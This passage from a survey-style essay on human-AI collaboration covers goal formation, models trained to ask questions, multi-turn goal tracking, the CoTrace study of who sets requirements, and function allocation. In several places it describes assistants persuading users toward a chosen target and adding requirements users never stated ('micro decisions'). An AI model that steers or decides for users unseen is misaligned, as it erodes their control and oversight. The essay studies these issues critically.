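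A related objection is that targets only seem to emerge, because the person had the preference all along and merely lacked the words or the occasion to express it. Fourati and colleagues concede this for some revealed targets. They think the objection fits refined targets less well, because a broad aim doesn't yet contain specific criteria, and constituted targets least well, because the standard itself changes. But this reply relies on their own categories, and the objector disputes whether any targets are constituted.

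Some researchers take positions in between. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) models a user who knows she wants a pet in her project but hasn't yet thought of a cat. She can't say what kind of pet she wants if asked, but she may recognize that a cat suits her when she sees one in a draft. The model treats this refinement as matching a latent preference, although she had not formed it before she saw the draft. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which concerns training AI on human ratings, suggests that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak but measurable preference for A, even if any single answer depends on what comes to mind. This stable tendency exists before the question is asked, but it may be too weak to settle the matter at hand.

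It also matters which kind of preference is supposed to have existed beforehand. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) distinguishes short-term wants, goals that are means to something else, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. The clinic manager surely valued getting patients seen before she spoke to the agent, and she may value it just as much afterwards. But that value leaves open whether she should measure unfilled slots, the wait for a first appointment, or the number of patients who never call back, and the interaction may settle which of these she pursues.

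An experiment could separate these possibilities. Fourati and colleagues propose watching for *path dependence*, in which people with similar initial targets end up with different ones because they saw different proposals. Suppose 40 managers of similar clinics each work with an agent. For half of them, the agent first reports that patients can't get through by phone. For the others, it first reports that new patients wait three weeks. There are three main possible results:

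- Both groups end up with the same measure of success. This would suggest that the managers had it all along, or that the facts of the clinic led them to it.
- The groups end up with different measures, but agree once each has heard what the other heard. The difference would then have been one of information.
- The groups still differ after hearing everything, and each stands by its own measure. This would be good evidence that the order of events helped form the target.

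Fourati and colleagues suggest a similar study, in which experts design a chart with an AI assistant, but they have not run it. They add that no single sign would prove emergence, since ordinary changes of mind can look the same. Existing observations of criteria drift are ambiguous in the same way. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), experts and lay users added criteria about formatting and readability after seeing a model's outputs. The paper leaves open how much their standards had changed and how much they were responding to those particular outputs. If a person still applied a criterion to different outputs a week later, it would more likely be her own standard.

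### Could a machine predict the whole path?

A more ambitious machine would model how the person's goal would change, as well as what she wants now. It could then skip the conversation and deliver what she would have wanted at the end. Fourati and colleagues give three replies.

The first is that small errors accumulate. They illustrate this with a target that has two possible values and switches in each round with a small probability, for reasons nobody can observe beforehand. If the probability is 5%, the best prediction is always that the target will stay the same. Even with a perfect model of the target, a machine has only a 0.95¹⁰⁰ chance, about 0.6%, of predicting all 100 rounds correctly.

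This does not fully support the argument. To skip the conversation, a machine has to predict only the final target, not the intermediate rounds. In the two-value model, the final target is also unpredictable, with nearly even odds after 100 rounds, but only because it never settles. A real user might reach the neighborhood café nearly every time, even by unpredictable routes. The model's switches also happen at random, so the target would change just as often if the person never looked at a draft. The model therefore shows that a target can be unpredictable, but not that the interaction formed it. Fourati and colleagues claim only that exact prediction of the path can be impossible.

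Their second reply is that some targets never become fixed. A painter's sense of what she is after may keep changing throughout her career, so a machine would have no final target to predict. This seems right, but it supports human participation only in open-ended work, whereas the clinic has to choose a message and send it.

The third reply supports their case better. Suppose the machine correctly predicts that the user will come to want a neighborhood café and produces one immediately. He may reject it, because he asked for a modern coffee shop and hasn't yet seen the images that would have changed his mind. His endorsement depends partly on the comparisons that the machine skipped.

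### Could a machine simply persuade?

The machine could then show the user the café along with the two or three images that would have changed his mind, and explain convincingly why a warm, quiet place suits him better. He would agree, and the whole exchange would take a minute.

Fourati and colleagues reply that the interaction is shorter but still takes place. If the explanation changes his priorities or draws his attention to something he had overlooked, it has the same effect as a longer conversation, and his target has still formed through an exchange with the system. The second premise of their argument still holds, because it requires some engagement but no minimum length.

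If we accept this reply, very little participation is left. The machine chose the target, the evidence and the reasons, and the user agreed. He was taking advice, and he may not have known that he needed any. If this exchange is enough to satisfy an argument, then the argument shows that somebody has to be convinced, but not that people must help decide what the problem is.

One possible reason for users to do more than agree is that they might contribute something the machine lacks, as the manager did when she asked her receptionists about the phone calls. This is complementarity, which Fourati and colleagues expect to weaken as AI improves. Another possible reason is that users ought to be able to examine the reasons, look at alternatives the machine left out, and reach a different result. Fourati and colleagues agree. They count steering as manipulation when it undermines a person's ability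 to recognize, contest or redirect it, and they want systems to preserve alternatives for the user to explore. But this reason rests on the value of people's control over their own aims, which belongs to Fourati and colleagues' second ground.

So the last reply does rely on the value of taking part, at least if it is meant to support more than a brief exchange. The emergence argument alone supports the narrower claim that when a standard depends on a person's own evaluation and has not yet formed, no result can meet it until something leads her to endorse it. Whether that should be a month of work together or a one-minute presentation depends on what she could still contribute and how much it matters to her to have worked it out herself.

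## Who shapes the problem in practice

A person who has to endorse the result may still do almost all of the work of shaping the problem, or almost none of it. How much they do depends partly on *initiative*, meaning who makes the next move by asking, proposing or acting. The clinic's agent took the initiative when it asked why patients had phoned before missing their visits. If it had waited for instructions, the manager would have had to think of that question herself.

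Initiative differs from *goal shaping*, which means introducing or changing the requirements that a result must meet. A person or AI can work independently for hours without changing the goal, or change it completely by asking one good question.

Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) is the usual starting point for designing software that shares the initiative with its user. In the summary of this line of work in *Mixed-Initiative Context* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system should combine automation with direct user control, such as editing or deleting, and let the partners negotiate who leads. This negotiation includes judging when a question is worth the interruption, as in the calculation about the clinic's two Mondays.

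Designers of earlier software could decide screen by screen when the program would interrupt. With a chatbot, this depends largely on training.

### Training a model to ask first

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This rewards one reply at a time. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) argues that rewarding single replies makes models passive, because people tend to prefer a reply that looks complete over one that asks a question, even when the question would lead to a better result two turns later.

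In one of their examples, a user asks for a Python function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model immediately writes a function that also converts the text to lowercase and removes common words, which the user never requested. The model trained by their method first asks which splitting tool the user prefers and how to handle errors. A language model that rates helpfulness scores the immediate answer higher because it looks more thorough. Both replies score zero when the code is tested, since one is wrong and the other contains no code yet, so the advantage of asking appears only after the user has answered.

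Wu and colleagues therefore reward each reply for where the conversation goes next:

reward(m) = E[R(conversation so far + m + what follows | g)]

Here m is the reply, g is the user's goal, R scores a whole conversation, and E is the average over possible continuations. In training, it works like this:

1. The model produces several possible replies.
2. A second language model plays a user who has the goal g, and continues the conversation from each reply. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between benefit and computing cost.
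3. Each conversation earns points for success at the task and for how well it engaged the user, as judged by a language model. It loses points for length.
4. Training makes the replies with the highest average scores more likely.

Wu and colleagues applied this to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and tested it with simulated users on editing documents, writing code and solving math problems. On average, the trained model did 18.5% better on these tasks than the best of the untrained versions, one of which was told to ask questions. The starting point was low, though, with the share of code that passed its tests rising from 11% to 14% and the share of correct math answers from 12.5% to 16.5%.

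They also asked 201 people to write a document with one of the models. People who used the trained model reported 17.6% higher satisfaction and finished about 10% sooner than those who used the original. One person who used the original complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything".

The trained model also asked for clarification when it didn't need to. On a separate set of questions, some of them ambiguous, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. It had become somewhat better at telling the two apart, but also more likely to ask in general.

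### Training a model to help users find out what they want

The simulated user in CollabLLM knows the goal from the start, so the assistant can learn it by asking. Asking doesn't help if the user has no answer. In an example from *DiscoverLLM*, a user wants an essay about a hard lesson and suggests "maybe a unique tone?" The assistant asks what kind of tone, and the user doesn't know. One draft is too emotional and the next too distant. Several turns later, the user realizes that the essay should reveal something personal but stay emotionally restrained.

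DiscoverLLM trains models with a simulated user who doesn't yet know everything they want, like someone who wants a pet but hasn't thought of a cat. The user's requirements form a tree from general to specific, and the user can discover a specific requirement only after the general one above it. The model uncovers a requirement by asking about exactly that point or by including a draft that meets it. Near misses also count toward discovery, because people learn what they want partly by seeing what they don't want. The model earns one point for each newly discovered requirement and loses up to one point for a long reply.

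The researchers built the trees by working backwards from finished stories, articles and drawings. A language model listed the requirements each piece satisfied, then generalized them step by step.

In creative writing, the best trained version of Qwen3-8B, another small open model, scored 45 out of 100 for discovery, compared with 39 for the same model when it was only instructed to help users discover their intent. The final pieces still met only about a third of the specific requirements. CollabLLM did slightly worse at discovery than the untrained model it started from, because it mostly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. The untrained Qwen model kept revising a single draft, however the user reacted, while the best trained version alternated between offering options and developing one.

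The results with real people are less impressive. In a study of 75 people who each wrote a story, poem or essay, 84% of those using the trained model rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model. With about 25 people in each group, that is a difference of one person. Some participants said the trained model "anticipated what I was thinking". Others found its options overwhelming, and one complained that it deleted an idea instead of adjusting it as asked.

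The simulated user never abandons a requirement once it has discovered it. This fits the study, where people really reversed a preference in only 4 of the 75 conversations, but the writing tasks took about 15 minutes and gave them little reason to change their minds. The clinic manager, by contrast, replaced her measure of success. The tree also contains every requirement the user could ever have, so the model can uncover a requirement but can't steer the user toward a new one. A real user who accepts a cat because the draft contained one might have accepted a parrot just as readily.

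### Losing the thread

The model has to act on the current version of the goal, whoever shapes it. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this by splitting complete instructions into pieces. One of their problems concerns Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes, and wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies the other facts one message at a time. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will say three hours, when the right answer is five.

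A language model played the user, and 15 models took the test on six tasks, including coding and database queries. Average performance fell from 90% when models received the whole instruction to 65% when they received it in pieces, and some of the drop appeared even in two-turn conversations. The models' best attempts were only slightly worse, and the main change was that results varied much more from one attempt to the next. Models filled gaps with guesses, offered complete solutions too early, and kept relying on those solutions after new information contradicted them.

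Researchers disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop to models misreading what users intend rather than a lack of ability, and they recovered much of the loss by addressing the misreading. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), giving models retrieved documents improved their answers to multi-step questions but didn't remove the loss over several turns, which was largest in absolute terms for the strongest retrieval method. The loss remained partly because splitting a question across turns leads the search to different documents.

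In those tests, the user had a complete goal from the start and revealed it gradually. The test by Tack and colleagues also had the user change their mind, and it covered newer models. Each conversation contained six changes: two new details, two corrections of earlier details, and two switches to a related task. The table compares the percentage of correct results when the whole request was given at once with the percentage after the six changes.

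| Task | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | 99.0 → 80.5 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 96.5 → 79.5 |
| Database queries | 80 → 71 | 75 → 72 | 75 → 68 |
| Web search | 65 → 57 | 51 → 40 | 55 → 52 |
| Fixing software | 86 → 80 | 86 → 84 | 86 → 72 |

Two of these models now lose fairly little on software. They do much better than GPT-5.1, which scored zero there after the changes, partly because it used up its 100 tool calls per turn exploring the code. Grok 4.20 also scored zero. The math results haven't improved in the same way. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 all ended between 80% and 83% on problems that each almost always solves when it gets the whole request at once. Tack and colleagues tested no Claude models, and models released since July 2026 may do better.

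Task switches lowered scores the most. GPT-5.5's math score fell two or three points with new details or corrections alone, and more than eleven with switches alone. A switch is the tested change closest to the clinic manager's fifth turn, in which she replaced the objective. Tack and colleagues also asked GPT-5.1 after each turn what the user currently wanted. It was right at least 96% of the time after new or corrected details, but 82% of the time after two switches.

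### Keeping the goal on record

One remedy is to keep a record of the user's goal and remind the model of it. Tack and colleagues tried this by restating everything the user currently wanted in every turn. On database queries with task switches, GPT-5.5 improved from 65% to 75%, still short of the 80% it reached when given the whole request at once. The reminders came from the test's script, so they were always accurate, whereas a record kept by a real system would sometimes be wrong. Even with accurate reminders, the model sometimes acted as if the user wanted something else.

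Other designs let both partners change the record. In the Cocoa system, which K. J. Kevin Feng and colleagues presented in 2026, a person and an agent plan a task together and then carry it out together. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two share an editable plan that shows the tasks, the roles and the progress so far. The person can redirect the agent, and the division of work can change along the way. At the clinic, such a plan might include writing the message, finding out when the phone line is busiest, and trying the message on 20 patients. The manager could take over the question about the phone line because she can ask the receptionists.

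Li and colleagues apply the idea to the conversation itself with Contextify, a system that shows messages as points on a map. A user can switch off an abandoned line of discussion so that the model stops drawing on it. The clinic manager, for example, could have switched off the discussion of reminder texts after turn 5. The AI can suggest starting a new branch when the topic drifts, or returning to the main one when a side question seems settled, but the user must approve the change. Only the AI's proposals need approval in Contextify, whereas the Rochester model required each partner to accept the other's proposals.

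A plan or a map covers one task or conversation. Molinaro and colleagues propose a lasting record of a worker's goals, which would connect each request to the broader purpose behind it. Each goal would answer seven questions, and the clinic's might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What? | Fewer unfilled slots |
| Who? | The clinic manager |
| Who else? | Receptionists, patients on the waiting list |
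| When? | Slots filled at least two hours ahead |
| Where? | Appointment system, text messages |
| Why? | More patients get seen |
| How? | Cancellation messages, offers to the waiting list |

The "why" and "how" of a goal link it to other goals, forming a network. The record would also include each goal's history and whether the person stated it or the system inferred it. The system could propose goals from documents, messages and meetings, and the person would revise and approve them.

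Molinaro and colleagues give reasons to involve both the person and the AI. They cite a 2008 study by Bond, Carlson and Keeney in which people often left out objectives they later recognized as important, so an AI's suggestions could help. But Chi and colleagues (2026) found that people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on equally relevant, better-worded goals from an AI. An AI that infers goals also relies mostly on what a person has already done, which may be a poor guide to what they want next.

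Molinaro and colleagues have not yet built or tested this proposal. They acknowledge that people may not want to keep such a record up to date, and that an employer could use it to monitor them. They also point out that an agent may fail to act on a correctly recorded goal, as GPT-5.5 did when given perfect reminders.

### CoTrace: counting who shaped the goal

Most existing conversations come with no record of who set which requirement. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) presents CoTrace, a method for reconstructing that record. It defines a goal as a pair, g = (o, R). The outcome o is what the partners are trying to produce, such as a day's itinerary for Manhattan. R is a set of requirements, each of which the result either meets or doesn't, such as "include a rest stop after lunch". Broad goals can contain narrower ones, such as a plan for the afternoon.

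A partner can shape a goal directly, by stating or changing a requirement, or indirectly, by saying or producing something that leads the other partner to do so. CoTrace uses language models to estimate both:

1. One model splits each message into single actions, such as asking, suggesting or providing code. It marks each as shaping the goal, carrying it out, or neither. A second model identifies the outcomes and links each action to one.
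2. For each outcome, the second model lists the requirements and notes when someone created, revised or deleted them.
3. A text-similarity measure finds earlier messages that may have influenced each requirement, and the second model judges whether they did. It gives an indirect influence a score from 1 to 3 and a direct one a score of 4 or 5.
4. CoTrace adds up the scores for each partner and each role.

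In symbols, the contribution of partner p in role ρ to requirement r is:

M(p, ρ, r) = Σ I(a → r), summed over p's actions a in role ρ

I(a → r) is the influence score of action a on requirement r. For the requirement that the clinic's message must not name the department, the manager scores 5 for stating it, and the agent might score 2 because its proposal to text patients prompted the requirement. The manager's share of the shaping is then 5/7, or 71%. For the new objective of fewer unfilled slots, the agent's question about the phone calls might get the maximum indirect score of 3 against the manager's 5, which gives the agent a share of 37.5%. So the partner who states a requirement gets more credit than a partner who prompted it once, however important the prompt was.

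### What 638 conversations contain

Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 public conversations with commercial chatbots about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. People did most of the shaping. The models did 11% to 26% of it, depending on the type of task, but 96% to 99% of the work of carrying out the goals.

The models rarely influenced the overall outcome, had more influence on its parts, and had the most on individual requirements. In programming, they added technical constraints, assumptions about the user's computer, and checks for correctness, which users rarely specified themselves. In writing and planning, they mostly added the kinds of requirements that users also set. As conversations about data analysis went on, the models came to generate more requirements than the users did.

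After the opening turns, a growing number of requirements came from a user whom the assistant had influenced. One of the researchers classified 30 of these by hand and found that in 18, the user was reacting to something the assistant had provided, such as a draft, background information or a plan. This is how the user in the coffee-shop example discovered that he wanted a neighborhood café. Of 30 requirements that assistants created under a user's influence, 14 made the user's broad aim or unstated preference more specific. In 9 others, the user had asked for something like a working program, and the assistant added the instructions for setting it up.

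These results depend on the judgment of language models, mainly GPT-5.2. One of the researchers checked more than 500 of the extracted goals, requirements and influences, and accepted 92% to 97% of each type. When Kim and colleagues randomly corrupted up to 30% of the labels, people still did most of the shaping and the models' share still rose with specificity. But this test can't detect a consistent bias. In the manual check, most of the mistakes about influence credited the wrong partner, and some of these mainly credited the user for requirements that the model had worked out from a broad request. Other models also extracted different requirements. Those from Claude 4.5 Sonnet overlapped with GPT-5.2's by 70%, and those from the smallest Llama model by only 28%. The exact shares are therefore less reliable than the overall pattern.

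The conversations are also old. The largest group, from OpenAI, involved GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and those from Google involved models up to Gemini 2.5. People may give current models broader requests, which would leave the models more requirements to fill in.

### Agents act more and shape less

Kim and colleagues also compared these chats with conversations between real people and GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash in Collaborative Gym, where a person and an agent work on the same task. The agent can send a message, use a tool or wait, so it can do a lot of work without talking to the person. The table shows the share of individual requirements that came from the AI, which is higher than the AI's share of all goal shaping.

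| Task | Chatbot | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|
| Academic writing | 33% | 5% |
| Data analysis | 47% | 6% |
| Planning | 38% | 18% |

The agents had more freedom to act but set far fewer requirements. However, the two sets of conversations involved different users, requests and models, any of which could explain part of the difference. Kim and colleagues therefore ran a simulation in which language models played both partners, using Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro in each role. In half of the 288 runs, the agent had to message its partner before every tool use. Agents contributed directly to 43% of the requirements with this rule and 25% without it.

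Without the rule, agents usually sent messages after acting, and 71% of the time they did so to report what they had done. A message sent before acting lets the agent state a plan or suggest a next step, which its partner can accept or change. At the clinic, an agent that must first write "I'm going to text patients the day before" gives the manager a chance to mention the reminder letter before the agent writes the program.

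### What happens when the user is vague

In a second simulation, Kim and colleagues varied how the simulated user behaved. The assistant created 31% of the requirements in the basic version, 70% when the user gave only tentative hints, and 51% when the user guided it with open questions and invitations to continue.

In one case, the simulated user mentioned two topics in navigation theory that "might be relevant" to a review of earlier research. The assistant turned this into several firm requirements, including that the section be one flowing narrative without subheadings, though the user had said nothing about subheadings. A vague request still has to produce a specific result, and here the assistant chose the details.

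The size of the effect is uncertain, though vagueness raised the assistant's share significantly in both settings. When Kim and colleagues analyzed the settings separately, the rise was 32 percentage points in the version with compulsory messages and 18 points in the other. Both are below the overall rise of 39 points, which probably depends on how they pooled the sessions. The simulated users were also told to be vague, whereas a real person may be vague about one thing and firm about another.

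Across the simulated sessions, the number of requirements had practically no correlation with the quality of the result (−0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1). The final results met 75% of the assistant's requirements and 63% of the user's, but assistants often stated a requirement and fulfilled it in the same turn. Without those cases, the results met 62% of the assistant's requirements, about the same as for the user's.

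The missing link between requirements and quality is only limited evidence on whether it helps or harms when the assistant sets a larger share of the requirements, because the correlation concerns the total number in a session, whichever partner set them. The quality scores also covered only two tasks, writing a review of earlier research and analyzing data, and the standard for each existed before the work began. If an analysis is scored on whether it reaches a known hypothesis, replacing the question with a better one doesn't raise the score. Likewise, the clinic's change of objective would have scored badly on a test of missed appointments.

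### What users notice

Kim and colleagues asked ten frequent AI users to work with a chatbot to plan a day in a city for their visiting parents. The participants rated how much they and the chatbot had contributed, looked at CoTrace's analysis of their conversation, and rated the contributions again.

Nine of the ten said the analysis helped them notice things they had missed. One was surprised at "how much the tool was making decisions without me explicitly stating them". Another agreed with the final plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". These decisions matter for checking the work, because people are unlikely to question a choice they don't know was made.

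The ratings changed in a more mixed way than the comments suggest. On a five-point scale, participants rated their own part in carrying out the plan 1.8 points lower on average after the analysis, and the chatbot's part 0.5 points higher. Their views on who had shaped the goal changed in different directions, and on average they gave the chatbot 0.4 points less credit than before. The analysis made people reconsider, but it didn't consistently persuade them that the chatbot had shaped their goals more than they thought.

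It's also unclear whether the new ratings were more accurate, since participants may have moved toward the scores on the screen. One objected that CoTrace gave him no credit for choosing among the chatbot's options, which he regarded as his main contribution. The sample was small, and people who rarely use AI, or who are planning something unfamiliar, may notice even less.

The same ten people also planned a different trip with a human partner. Some set nearly all the requirements and others almost none, with individual shares of the goal shaping ranging from 7% to 100%, compared with 36% to 92% with the chatbot. Indirect influence made up 25% of the remarks that had any influence with the chatbot, and 15% between people. Kim and colleagues think this is because people more often acknowledge a suggestion and settle it within a few turns. One participant met "a lot of pushback" from a human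 partner over where to go, and another said the partner's questions led them to reconsider the original goal.

Knowing who shaped a goal doesn't settle how much credit each partner deserves. Two graduate students, acting as teaching assistants, reviewed how two other students had used a chatbot on the same assignment, first from the conversations alone and then with CoTrace. In three of four cases, they changed their estimates of how much the student had relied on the chatbot, but neither changed a grade. One gave a zero to the student who had relied on the chatbot more, and the other gave the same student 100.

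## Dividing cognitive work

CoTrace reconstructs who contributed what after a conversation has ended. Designers of human-machine systems have to decide much of this beforehand through *function allocation*, which means assigning each part of a task to the person or the machine. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) lists three traditional strategies: giving each part to whichever partner does it better, automating everything a machine can do, and choosing the cheapest arrangement.

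Suppose the clinic's physician wants to know whether vitamin D supplements prevent falls in his patients over 75. He has one afternoon and an AI agent to help with a systematic review, a study that gathers all the trials on a question and combines their results. Someone has to define the exact question, find the trials, copy the results from 40 papers, judge which trials to trust, calculate an overall estimate and decide what to tell patients.

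### Fitts's list

The best-known version of the first strategy comes from a 1951 report on air traffic control, edited by the American psychologist Paul Fitts. It compared people with "present-day machines" in 11 statements, which de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reproduce. In slightly shortened form, they are:

| People appeared better at | Machines appeared better at |
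|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly to signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant facts | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
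| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Researchers later nicknamed this the MABA-MABA list, for "men are better at, machines are better at". If the list were applied literally, the physician would remember and judge the trials, and the computer would do the arithmetic.

Fitts and his coauthors warned that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do. By 1962 he had decided that making the list was "trivial and somewhat misleading". He had also noticed a paradox. Once psychologists understand exactly how a person performs a function, engineers should be able to build a machine that performs it at least as well, so a function stays with people only while nobody fully understands it.

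De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a theory that explains choices designers have already made, not as a manual for designers. They note that in aviation, robotics and cars, machines mostly do the routine work and people diagnose and plan, as the list would predict. That is a reasonable defense of the 1951 report, but it doesn't help the physician much. He has to decide what to hand to an agent that didn't exist a year ago, so there are no established choices for a theory to explain.

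None of the 11 statements is about deciding what the work is for. The report treated requirements such as safety and efficiency as the goal of the system, so the designers had formulated the problem before they compared abilities.

### Levels and stages of automation

The 1951 report also described four roles for the air traffic controller, ranging from fully automatic control to human control with good displays. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, published a finer scale with ten levels:

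1. The computer offers no help, and the person does everything.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action before it goes ahead.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if the person asks.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
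10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

A single level can't describe a whole job. The physician's agent might search the databases without asking him (level 7) but only suggest what to tell patients (level 4). *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore grades four kinds of work separately: gathering information, analyzing it, deciding, and acting. In this model, the physician's agent rates high on gathering, fairly high on analysis, and low on deciding. It is at the bottom of the scale for acting because it never contacts a patient.

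Parasuraman and colleagues also changed the basis for choosing a level of automation. In their model, designers first consider how the automation will affect the person's performance, including workload, grasp of the situation, tendency to overtrust the machine, and skills. They then consider how reliable the machine is and how serious its errors would be. It is less clear how well such models predict what happens in practice. Jamieson and Skraaning, responding to another researcher's critique, agree that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

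Other designers let the level of automation change during the work, for example by having the machine take over when the person is overloaded. This approach is called adaptive automation, and the difficult part is deciding what to adjust and when.

The four stages begin with gathering information, so they come after somebody has decided what the information is for. The second level on the older scale, where the machine offers a complete set of options, rests on a similar assumption, because a set of options can only be complete in relation to a question. If the agent lists every dose of vitamin D from none to the maximum, the list is complete as a set of doses, but it leaves out reviewing the patients' sleeping pills, which can also cause falls. Even at a low level of automation, then, a machine can set the limits of the problem without anyone having given it that job.

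### Why the parts can't simply be swapped

All these schemes divide a task into parts to decide who should do each one. They tend to assume that reassigning one part leaves the others unchanged, an assumption critics call the *substitution myth*. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) argue that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so designers can't calculate its effects simply by reassigning tasks.

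For example, the physician may let the agent copy out the results because the work is tedious and the agent is faster. But when he copied them himself, he also read the papers. He might have noticed that most participants were healthier than his patients, or that many took sleeping pills. Judging the trials is still his task, but he now does it from a spreadsheet, without having read the papers. Licklider wanted computers to take over this kind of clerical work so that people could think. The objection implies that people may do some of their thinking during the clerical work.

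A shipping accident shows the same effect. *On Your Watch* (Lützhöft and Dekker, 2002) reconstructs the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* from the crew's perspective. In 1995 the ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston when the cable to its satellite navigation antenna came loose. The receiver began estimating the position from speed and heading, and the autopilot steered by those estimates for about 34 hours. The bridge display showed the ship on its planned track, but it had drifted about 17 miles off course, and it ran aground near Nantucket. Formally, the machine had taken over navigation and the officers had kept the task of watching, but watching a display calls for different checks than working out where the ship is.

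*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* raises a similar possibility about airliner cockpits, where problems may come from too much automation, human error, or a breakdown in coordination between the crew and the machine. Dekker and Woods favor the coordination explanation, and would replace the question of who does what with "How do we make them get along together?"

De Winter and Dodou criticize this objection, complaining that theories of this kind don't explicitly settle whether to automate a particular function and are hard to test. They cite another researcher, Gavan Lintern, who thinks nobody who wants to work with engineers can abandon function allocation. He has a point, because somebody still has to decide whether the agent copies out the results. But the objection does establish that the designer then has to reexamine every other part of the task.

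### Person and machine as one unit

Since the early 1980s, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods have gone further, arguing for studying the person and the machine together as a *joint cognitive system*, a single unit that pursues goals and adjusts its behavior in response to events. The main question about such a unit is how well it stays in control when conditions change.

For the physician, the question would be whether he or his agent would notice that a journal had retracted one of the 40 trials. It doesn't matter which of them notices, as long as the estimate changes as a result. An analyst can also draw the boundary of the unit differently for different purposes, including only the physician and the agent or adding the nurses who hear about falls from patients.

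Treating the human and the machine as a unit captures failures that a list of tasks would miss, such as the loose cable on the *Royal Majesty*, where the officers and the autopilot each did roughly what their task required. It is less helpful for attributing responsibility or goals. A patient who receives bad advice needs to know who is answerable, and "the joint system" is not an adequate reply. The approach also doesn't show whether, when the two formulate a problem, the physician chose the goals, the agent suggested them, or they never agreed.

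### Coactive design

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) starts from joint activity theory, which treats coordination as the partners' shared responsibility. It turns the theory into a method for engineers to design joint work between people and robots.

Johnson and colleagues distinguish dependence from interdependence. A partner is dependent when it lacks the *capacity* for an activity, meaning the knowledge, skills, abilities or resources needed to do it competently. Time counts as a resource, so a physician who knows how to read 40 papers but has only one afternoon is dependent. *Interdependence* is the set of relationships that partners rely on to manage such dependencies. The work can't go ahead without the hard relationships, while the soft ones only improve it, as when one partner warns the other about something unexpected. Johnson and colleagues believe that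 the handling of soft relationships often separates great teams from good ones.

Relationships also create new needs. A blind person who relies on a guide dog, for example, needs a way to tell the dog where to go.

The method has six steps:

1. Break the task into subtasks and list the capacities that each one requires.
2. List the possible arrangements, naming who performs each subtask and who supports the performer.
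3. Rate each partner's capacity to perform and to support, using four colors.
4. Look for useful combinations, such as a performer who is unreliable and a supporter who can make up for it.
5. For each combination worth having, work out what the partners must be able to observe, predict and direct in each other.
6. Build the features that make this possible, then check the whole table again, because every new feature can alter the other relationships.

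| Color | For the performer | For the supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Could make the result more reliable |
| Orange | Can do some of it, but not enough | Must help if the work is to succeed |
| Red | Can't do it | Can't help |

Here is how the table might look for the vitamin D review. The ratings are assumptions about one physician and one agent.

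| Subtask | Agent performs | Physician supports | Physician performs | Agent supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle the question | Orange: doesn't know these patients | Orange: describes them | Yellow: may overlook other causes of falls | Yellow: lists causes that the trials mention |
| Find the trials | Yellow: may miss some | Yellow: remembers others | Orange: has one afternoon | Orange: searches the databases |
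| Copy out the results | Yellow: misreads some tables | Yellow: checks a sample | Orange: has too many papers | Orange: does the rest |
| Judge each trial | Yellow: may miss an odd choice of dose | Yellow: spots it | Yellow: grows less strict when tired | Yellow: applies the same checklist every time |
| Combine the results | Green | Red | Orange: knows too little statistics | Orange: calculates |
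| Decide what to advise | Yellow: can't see how frail a patient is | Yellow: has examined the patient | Yellow: may forget a finding | Yellow: brings it up |

Under Fitts's approach, the designer would pick the better performer in each row. In this table, only one cell under "performs" is green, so in almost every row the designer gains something by supporting a relationship between the partners.

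In the third row, suppose the agent copies out the results while the physician checks a sample. The physician must be able to *observe* each number next to the passage it came from, since a bare spreadsheet gives him nothing to check the numbers against. He must be able to *predict* that the agent will mark any number it is unsure of before using it in the calculation. He must also be able to *direct* the agent, so that when he corrects a number, the agent updates the estimate and looks for the same mistake in other papers.

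The agent also needs a record of which numbers he has checked, information about when he will be available, and a way to send him back to a paper that contradicts itself. Johnson and colleagues stress that the aim is sufficient information, because too much can be as harmful as too little. For example, an agent that asked him to confirm all 40 papers would use up the afternoon.

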